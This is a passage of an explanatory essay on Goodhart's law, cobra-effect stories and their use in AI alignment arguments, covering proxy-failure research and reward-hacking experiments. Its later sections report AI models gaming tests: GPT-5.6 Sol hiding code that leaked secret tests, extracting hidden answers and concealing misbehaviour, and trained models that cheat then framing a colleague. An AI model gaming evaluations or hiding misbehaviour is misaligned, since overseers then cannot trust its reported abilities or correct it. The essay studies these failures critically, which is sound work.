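| Best for a weight target | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 3,000 kg | 300 |
| Cheapest way to meet both | 150 | 0 | 40 | 190 | 1,500 kg | 270 |

The second target guarantees that customers get some small nails and some large ones, but it still leaves them without medium nails, as in Newsweek's story about Kuibyshev. If the planners then notice the 30 spare hours and raise the targets to 200 boxes and 1,800 kg, the works can meet them only by making 150 boxes of small nails and 50 of large, so a manager who wanted to make medium nails would have to miss the plan.

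More sizes would make this worse, because a factory that could make twenty sizes would never need more than two of them to meet two totals with the least labour. Planners can control the mix by setting a separate target for each size, but the manager can still save effort on whatever nobody measures, such as the points of the nails or the quality of the steel.

Thomas and Uminsky recommend using several metrics because they are harder to game together. They cite the law firm Clifford Chance, which stopped basing bonuses on billable hours alone and adopted seven criteria, including quality of work. The nail factory story supports this advice but also shows its limits, since two accurate totals can still leave a large gap between what is measured and what builders need. Thomas and Uminsky also recommend combining numbers with qualitative accounts, which here would mean asking builders which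 nails they can't buy.

### Manheim and Garrabrant's four variants

Manheim and Garrabrant sort these failures by what breaks the link between the proxy and the goal. Garrabrant had set out the four variants in a 2017 post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, using examples from basketball.

- Regressional: the proxy equals the goal plus some noise, so anyone who selects high scores also selects lucky errors. Height helps in basketball, but a random seven-footer is probably not as good as the best player, who is only 6 feet 3 in Garrabrant's example.
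- Extremal: at extreme values the proxy no longer goes with the goal as it did in the ordinary range. The tallest man on record, at 8 feet 11, needed leg braces to walk.
- Causal: someone raises the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the goal. A person who wants to be taller notices that basketball players are tall, and takes up basketball.
- Adversarial: someone with different goals exploits the proxy. Hopeful players lie about their height.

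The regressional variant is the mildest. If ability and noise vary equally and both follow a normal curve, candidates who score 10 points above average are, on average, only 5 points above average in ability. The highest scorer is still the best choice, but is probably less able than the score suggests. Extremal failures are harder to anticipate, according to *Embedded Agency* (2019), because the system's behaviour can change sharply as someone pushes it further.

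Garrabrant could not think of a good AI example of the causal variant, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) suggested one. Informative answers tend to be long, so a model trained to score answers may learn to favour length. Selecting answers by that model's score then produces longer answers that are no better.

Manheim and Garrabrant classify the cobra effect under the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law and define two kinds. In a "normal" cobra effect, a regulator rewards people according to a metric, and they raise the metric by changing a cause the regulator had not noticed or had treated as constant. In a "non-causal" cobra effect, people only choose among the options they already have, but select so strongly for the metric that it stops tracking the goal.

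Neither definition requires the problem to get worse. Cutting the tail off a live rat counts as a normal cobra effect, although it adds no rats. The paper describes the Delhi story as "supposed". Its version ends with more cobras than before but leaves out the release of the bred cobras, so it doesn't explain where the extra ones came from.

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) tells the Delhi story as fact but more clearly separates the gaming of the bounty from the harm done by cancelling it. The paper concludes that designers may have to choose between keeping a scheme that doesn't work and making things worse by ending it. The harm from cancelling, which has no counterpart in the nail story, isn't caused by a faulty proxy, because by then there is no bounty left to game.

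| Case | What people did | Closest variant |
|---|---|---|
| Delhi cobras, as told | Bred the animal | Normal cobra effect |
| Hanoi rat farms | Bred the animal | Normal cobra effect |
| Russian HFC-23 plants | Made more waste per tonne of product | Normal cobra effect |
| Hanoi tails from live rats | Produced the proof alone | Normal cobra effect |
| Von Koenigswald's skull | Broke large pieces into small ones | Normal cobra effect |
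| Soviet nails | Chose the sizes that suited the target | Non-causal cobra effect, through an extremal failure |
| Fort Benning pigs | Spread food as bait | Causal, if the bait raised the numbers |
| British money, 1971–73 | Competed for deposits under new rules | Causal |

The variants are less useful than the three mechanisms for choosing a remedy, because they put breeding and tail-cutting in the same category. But the variants better distinguish the nail factory from the bounties, and Goodhart's case from both.

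The last row of the table is open to dispute. *Goodhart Taxonomy* calls the adversarial variant the primary mechanism behind Goodhart's original law. In the post's model, the adversary knows which proxy the regulator uses and gains by pushing it up. British banks had different goals from the Bank of England, but they had no such reason to raise the money total. The adversarial label fits the earlier rule on liquid assets better, because banks could get round that rule and keep lending. Manheim and Garrabrant acknowledge that their categories do not match what Goodhart and others originally discussed.

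The adversarial category is also the least developed. The post *(Some?) Possible Multi-Agent Goodhart Interactions* calls the paper's treatment of it incomplete and too focused on one agent facing one regulator. The Ryazan case supports this criticism, because the Moscow officials who should have checked the meat figures also wanted them to be high.

### When optimising a proxy harms the goal

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) study how much harm a proxy can do as people select for it more strongly. They write the proxy as *M* = *G* + *ξ*, where *G* is the goal and *ξ* is the discrepancy between the proxy and the goal. They keep only the options with the highest *M* and calculate how *G* changes as the selection becomes stricter.

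Whether a very high score is good evidence of a high *G* depends mainly on how often very large errors occur (the tail of the discrepancy). If the errors follow a normal curve, huge ones are so rare that a very high score is still good evidence. If they follow a power law, huge errors are much more common. When the goal also has an upper limit, an extreme score then almost always comes from a freak error and is very weak evidence about the goal.

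| Goal and discrepancy | What happens to the goal as selection gets stricter | 2024 label | 2025 label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both normal | Keeps rising | Very weak | Benign |
| Limited goal, exponential discrepancy | Rises, then levels off | Weak | Weak |
| Limited goal, power-law discrepancy | Rises, then falls back to the average for all options | Strong | Weak |
| Largest errors tend to go with the worst outcomes | Can fall without limit | Infinite | Strong |

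The labels in the last column follow the definitions in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025), which depend on the value the goal reaches. The law is benign if the correlation between proxy and goal fades among the top scorers but the goal still reaches its maximum, weak if the goal stays below its maximum, and strong if the goal sinks to its minimum. If the proxy stays informative and the goal reaches its maximum, there is no Goodhart effect. El-Mhamdi and Hoang had earlier used "weak" and "strong" differently, calling the law weak when the correlation among the top scorers fades to zero and strong when it turns negative.

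In the first three rows, the discrepancy is independent of the goal. An option with a higher *G* is therefore at least as likely to reach a given score as one with a lower *G*, so the selected options can't be worse on average than options chosen at random. Strict selection may lose most of the gain from moderate selection, but it can't produce a cobra effect.

The result can be worse than doing nothing only if the proxy overstates the worst options most. A cobra farm is such an option, because the more live cobras it keeps, the more dead ones it can hand in and the more can escape.

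El-Mhamdi and Hoang also give a rule of thumb for how strict selection can safely be when large errors are common. If the correlation between proxy and goal is 0.9, it is risky to select less than roughly the top half of the options. Selecting only the top 1% safely requires a correlation of about 0.99995.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang's simulation of a recommendation algorithm shows how badly a well-correlated proxy can fail. The proxy underestimates how much people's tastes shift towards what they have already seen. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, proxy and goal had a correlation of 0.8. The highest goal score was 56,539, but the version with the highest proxy score had a goal score of only 986. They don't present this simple model as compelling evidence about real systems.

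Majka and El-Mhamdi drop the assumption of independence and find that how the discrepancy depends on the goal can matter as much as the discrepancy's tail. When the goal and the discrepancy both follow normal curves, their formula shows the goal rising with the proxy as long as the goal and proxy were positively correlated to begin with. They guarantee this correlation by assuming that the goal varies more than the discrepancy. In another example, large discrepancies tend to occur where the goal is low, and strict selection drives the goal towards zero. The goal approaches zero faster when the discrepancy has a lighter tail, the opposite of what the earlier results would suggest.

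Marklund and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by considering an agent's abilities instead of the tails. An agent with sufficiently limited abilities can use a proxy to improve on the status quo, however little information the proxy contains about the true goal. They call this result "Goldilocks' Law". In their model, a sufficiently capable agent pursuing the same proxy causes a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also warns against reading Manheim and Garrabrant's mechanisms as proof that every proxy becomes harmful, since the effects depend on the measure, the available choices and the environment.

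The results on tails apply most directly to selection from a fixed set of options, as when the nail manager chooses among the sizes he can already make. They apply less directly to bounties, because Majka and El-Mhamdi leave out adversarial players, and a bounty gives people a reason to invent options that the payer never considered. For instance, Hanoi's suburbs probably had no rat farms before the city paid for rat tails.

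## The stories as arguments about AI systems

Writers on AI alignment often tell one of these stories and then move directly to AI systems. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* describes a dog in Paris, then the Delhi cobras, and immediately afterwards the boat-racing agent. In 1908, the story goes, people gave the dog a steak for pulling a drowning child out of the Seine. It kept rescuing children and earning steaks until people realised that it was pushing the children in. The paper calls the Delhi story an "anecdote", but it tells both stories as fact and cites no source for either.

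*Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (Worley, 2019) presents the rats of Hanoi and the cobra farms of India as similar cases, citing Vann for the rats and Siebert for the cobras. Vann worked from archives, while Siebert passed on an anecdote, but the paper cites both in the same way and doesn't indicate that Siebert is a much weaker source.

Worley's argument relies less on the stories than on the optimizer's curse, which works like the regressional variant of Goodhart's law. The option with the best estimate tends to turn out worse than estimated, but choosing it is usually still no worse than choosing at random. Worley concludes that attempts to align a mindless AI by adjusting its algorithms or behaviour will "reliably" produce one that diverges from human values. The curse and a few failed bounties are far too little evidence for that conclusion.

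Kevin Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a technical overview of training by reward, tells the cobra story alongside *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, in which an enchanted broom fetches water until the room floods. In Murphy's version, people raise cobras and cut off their heads for the reward, and the town ends up with more cobras. He leaves out the release of the snakes, so the extra cobras must be those the breeders still keep. He calls both stories "parables". This is accurate for the broom story, which comes from a poem by Goethe, but readers could easily take the cobra story for history.

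Other texts are more careful. AISafety's *What is Goodhart's law?*, an online explainer, says in a footnote that the nail factory story may be fictional. The July 2026 version of LessWrong's wiki page on Goodhart's law tells a "Soviet story" about a factory that made tiny shoes, and applies the lesson to powerful AI a few sentences later.

| Text | Story | Warning to readers |
|---|---|---|
| Worley | Hanoi rats, Indian cobra farms | None |
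| *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* | Paris dog, Delhi cobras | Only the word "anecdote" |
| *Reinforcement Learning* | Cobras, enchanted broom | Only the word "parables" |
| Synthesis AI | Delhi cobras | Seems to be an exaggeration |
| *AI Safety 101* | Nail factory | None |
| *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* | Nail factory | "Apocryphal" |
| AISafety | Nail factories | Possibly fictional |
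| LessWrong's wiki page | Shoe factory | Only the word "story" |

Some writers use neither story. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a textbook-style chapter, introduces specification gaming with a 1954 experiment by the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner. By its account, rats pressed a lever up to 7,000 times an hour to stimulate the reward centres of their brains. The experiment is documented, but it does not show a proxy standing in for a goal, because the lever delivered the reward directly.

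*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) credits Goodhart and Strathern separately and applies the law to benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models. A benchmark score is a weaker measure of a model's ability once developers have trained the model on public data that includes the questions. *Governing AI Agents* (2025), a legal paper, cites Siebert for popularising the term "cobra effect", and his book is a good source for that.

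### A machine-written history of specification gaming

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) includes an article on the history of specification gaming that the AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote in the style of a magazine. It is presented as a *Scientific American* article by James Chen from April 2035. Jose and Stastny had used other Claude models to describe a fictional world in which researchers welcome reward hacking, and to think of documents that might exist there. They label the article as synthetic and explain how they made it.

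The article mixes real events with invented ones.

| Claim in the article | Status |
|---|---|
| A boat-racing agent went round in circles in 2016 | Real |
| Goodhart saw in 1975 that regularities collapse under control | Real, but the article's first example is inflation and unemployment |
| English hospitals gamed a four-hour waiting target | Real, but the target dates from the early 2000s, not the late 1990s |
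| Teachers in Atlanta altered pupils' test answers | Real |
| A Berkeley researcher's 2023 paper changed how the field saw reward hacking | Almost certainly invented, like the researcher |
| Anthropic's "Project Looking Glass" raised the accuracy of evaluation criteria from 74% to 92% | Invented |
| A RAND study of 2029 found 61% fewer safety incidents | Invented |
| Cambridge University Press published the standard book on the subject in 2031 | Invented |

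The article shows how easily a new untraced story could start, though it doesn't mention cobras or nails. The Delhi story spread for years without a date or an official's name, whereas a language model can supply names, institutions and percentages immediately. Jose and Stastny also print a shorter extract that leaves out the byline and the 2035 date. Anyone who copied that extract without its caption would pass on something that reads like ordinary journalism.

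### From paid people to trained systems

Alignment writers rarely spell out the argument behind the stories, but it seems to go like this:

1. People who are paid by a proxy raise the proxy at the goal's expense.
2. Training selects an AI system by its score on a proxy.
3. The system will therefore raise the proxy at the goal's expense.

The claim that people game proxies is true only if it is qualified with "sometimes". Most of the tails in Hanoi probably came from wild rats, hardly anyone in Bengal tried to earn the snake reward, and officials in Kirov cheated much less than those in Ryazan. The human cases therefore support the conclusion that an AI system may game its proxy, but not that it will.

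The statement about training is closer to the truth, at least for reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. But designers usually don't select by score alone. As Murphy's overview explains, they often subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model:

value in training = score − *β* × distance from the original model

Suppose an honest version of a model scores 8 at a distance of 1, and a version that games the test scores 10 at a distance of 5. If *β* is 1, the honest version scores higher after the penalty, 7 to 5. If *β* is 0.2, the gaming version scores higher, 9 to 7.8. The penalty can therefore prevent some gaming, but it does little against a trick close to what the model already does.

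Even if both statements are true, the conclusion follows only if selection by score affects a system the way payment affects a person. The stories can't show this, because they don't involve trained systems. Experiments on AI can test the conclusion directly.

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues tested the effect of optimising for a proxy reward in small artificial worlds, such as a grid that an agent crosses one square at a time (*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, 2023). They gave each world a true reward and blended it with another, randomly chosen reward in different proportions to make ten proxies. They optimised the agent's behaviour for each proxy with increasing strength. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose at first and later fell.

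They explain the fall with geometry. Each policy (a rule for what to do in every situation) corresponds to a point in a many-sided solid, and optimising a reward means moving as far as possible in one direction. At first, raising the proxy reward usually raises the true reward as well. When the path reaches a face of the solid, it has to turn, and the new direction may lower the true reward. They use this to derive a rule for stopping early enough to avoid the fall.

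The 19.3% figure isn't an estimate for real AI systems, because the worlds were tiny and the rewards random. It also includes any fall from the peak, even when the agent still did better than at the start. But it is strong evidence against the idea that optimising a proxy always ends badly. Karwowski and colleagues call the effect common but not universal.

Evidence also comes from language models, which developers often train using a second model that has learned to predict which answers people prefer. According to *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), the language models frequently exploit faults in this second model and produce text that it rates highly but human readers rate badly.

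### Interests, knowledge and choice

Someone could reasonably object that the people in the stories had a motive for cheating that a system in training doesn't have. A cobra breeder wants money and knows that the government wants fewer snakes, while the boat-racing agent had no use for points and no understanding of what a race is for.

*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) argues that an incentive affects a finished system only if it enters the agent's decision problem. If a user promises a chatbot fifty pounds for a good answer, the money itself changes nothing unless the chatbot's design makes payment affect its choices.

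The objection applies to promises of payment but not to rewards in training, because training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well, whether or not the system wants the reward. The agents in the grid worlds had no wishes or knowledge of anyone's purpose, and the true reward still fell in about a fifth of the experiments. The Paris dog, if it existed, is a better comparison than the cobra breeders, because it could have learned that pulling children from the water led to steak without understanding why people valued the rescues.

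Not knowing what a target is for also removes some reasons for restraint. Aleksei Evtiukhin complained to Khrushchev about the false meat deliveries in Ryazan because he knew what the deliveries were for. An AI system that has information only about its score can't hold back for that reason.

The right remedy also depends on whether a system games its proxy because it doesn't know the goal or because it doesn't care about it. After telling the cobra story, Murphy recommends the computer scientist Stuart Russell's proposal that designers leave a system uncertain about what people want, so that it has a reason to ask before doing something doubtful. This could have stopped the broom in Murphy's other parable from flooding the room, but it wouldn't have helped with the cobra breeders, who already knew what the government wanted.

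Another objection is that people decide to cheat, whereas training only selects among the behaviours that a system happens to produce. This is a real difference, and it affects which kinds of gaming to expect. A breeder can plan a farm and feed snakes for two years before earning anything. Training can't strengthen a trick that the system has never tried. If the system hits on a trick with probability *p* in each attempt, the chance that it does so at least once in *n* attempts is

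1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

In 100,000 tries, a system will almost certainly find a trick that turns up once in 10,000, but it has only a 0.1% chance of finding one that turns up once in 100 million. Blind trial and error should therefore find simple tricks, such as driving a boat in circles, much more often than long schemes with no reward until the end.

Language models complicate this because they have been trained on text about cheating and can plan. Jose and Stastny gave a model 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, so that a correct program would fail. The model could pass by, for example, ending the program before the tests ran or writing in the expected answers. In the runs where it began to cheat, it cheated almost every time by the end. This is good evidence that training can turn an occasional trick into a habit, but little evidence of how often that happens in ordinary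 training, because the instructions had hinted at the tricks.

The experiment also found a danger that has no counterpart in the stories. Models that had learned to cheat on the tests behaved worse in unrelated situations, such as one in which the model could frame a colleague for breaking the law. Leaving out one test that critics consider unrealistic, Jose and Stastny found a small increase in the ordinary model's average score for bad behaviour, from 0.265 to 0.298. The score of a model that had first read thousands of machine-written documents in favour of reward hacking rose from 0.298 to 0.432, although the documents were meant to prevent such a rise.

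People can game a proxy without deciding to. The forum post *The natural state is goodhart* describes a conversation in which the writer's mentor agreed to snap her fingers whenever she heard something helpful. The writer immediately noticed a pull towards earning snaps instead of solving the problem. This is one person's account of one conversation, but many people will recognise the experience, and it is closer to training than planning a snake farm is.

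*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) draws a broader comparison with finance. When developers fix one form of reward hacking, another tends to appear in something they weren't checking, much as banks find a way round each new regulation. The paper treats this pattern as a sign of a deeper structural cause. The example of the nail factory with two targets shows what such a cause could be, since the manager could always save effort on something the planners hadn't measured. But similar patterns can have different causes, so the resemblance to banking is a reason to investigate but only weak evidence of a structural cause.

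### GPT-5.6 Sol and the tests it cheated on

In 2026, a finished AI system gamed a measure of its own ability. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, was trying to find out how long a task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, and published the results on 26 June. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR gave the model more than 100 programming tasks that take people anywhere from a few minutes to a day, then calculated the length of task it would complete half the time, called its "50% time horizon".

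METR counted it as cheating if GPT-5.6 Sol exploited a bug in the test environment or used a method the task didn't allow. In its intermediate submissions for one task, the model hid code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic software.

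The time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | None given |

Suppose a model tries ten tasks that each take a person 20 hours. It solves four honestly, cheats on three and fails three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the tester discards the three cheating attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success. Whether the model's time horizon reaches 20 hours therefore depends on the scoring rule.

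Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. METR judged from other test scores and the general trend in AI that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. The French in Hanoi had no second measure of this kind for estimating how many rats were left.

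The evidence for the cheating is strong, because METR ran the tasks itself and had access to the model's reasoning. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the report, but METR says this did not change its conclusions. OpenAI also had little reason to want a report that its new model cheats.

The case works most like the Hanoi tails, since the model produced the proof of success without doing the work. It doesn't support the idea, found in the cobra story, that gaming enlarges the problem. It also doesn't show why the model cheated. METR was testing a finished model and offered it no reward. The model may have learned to cheat in training, where passing tests often earns a reward, but METR didn't investigate this. METR believes the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can also affect how often a model cheats.

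Retellings have already simplified the case. The headline of The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* says that the model cheats more than any before it, but METR had limited its comparison to detected cheating, public models and one kind of software. The article says that the model exploited bugs, extracted solutions and "then tried to cover its tracks". METR reports that the model concealed misbehaviour, based on its own observations and incidents that OpenAI had described, but doesn't say that the concealment followed those particular cheats.

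### What the argument loses without the stories

If the cobra and nail stories are false, the case that people game proxies is almost as strong, because there is much better evidence from Hanoi's rat-catchers, Ryazan's officials and Russia's chemical plants. The claim that AI systems game proxies is unaffected, because it should rest on tests of AI systems. But the cobra story is the simplest example of a payment enlarging the problem it targets, and without it writers who need an example have to explain carbon credits.

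A false story can still be a good illustration. *The Sorcerer's Apprentice* is fiction, but it explains the danger of an instruction with no stopping point. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) makes the same point as the cobra story with an imaginary cleaning robot that earns a reward for each mess it cleans up, and so makes more messes. The robot is openly hypothetical, so the example can't mislead anyone about history.

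One way to tell whether a writer is using a story as evidence is to ask whether a fable would work as well. It would in Murphy's section, because he only wants readers to understand how a reward can go wrong. Worley offers the rats and cobras as known cases of Goodhart's law and adds that further examples "abound". He is also telling readers that such failures are common, so replacing the stories with fables would weaken his section.

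Even true stories are poor evidence of how common a failure is. People retell stories about bounties that went wrong and forget the bounties that worked, so a collection of stories will contain mostly failures even if failures are rare. Karwowski and colleagues could give a failure rate because they also counted the experiments in which nothing went wrong.

Retelling also tends to make the gaming look more certain and more complete. In the Delhi story, the breeders fool the government completely and the city ends up worse off, but nobody in the records proved that any cobra came from a farm. The nail story has also gained detail. Curated SQL's *Goodhart's Law and KPIs* (2026), a post on a database blog, quotes a version in which the Soviet Union set its quota in tonnes of nails in 1974, although *Time* had printed the story in 1964.

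The stories mostly exaggerate how clever the cheating was. The documented methods include cutting off a tail, reselling meat on paper and ending a computer program before anyone can test it. They don't always exaggerate its scale. Ryazan's officials falsified or bought in more than half of 150,000 tonnes of meat, which is a bigger deception than a single nail, and all the Russian projects that Schneider and Kollmuss studied increased their waste gas.

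Someone who tests AI systems with the cobra farm in mind may look for an elaborate scheme and miss a program that simply stops early. They may also expect gaming to ruin the whole result, but GPT-5.6 Sol still had an estimated time horizon of 11.3 hours when METR counted every detected cheat as a failure.

In most versions of the Delhi story the government also finds out, which may lead readers to expect that they will too. METR was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also catch worse behaviour. But METR says it could become more worried if future models show far fewer signs of cheating, because they may have learned to avoid detection.
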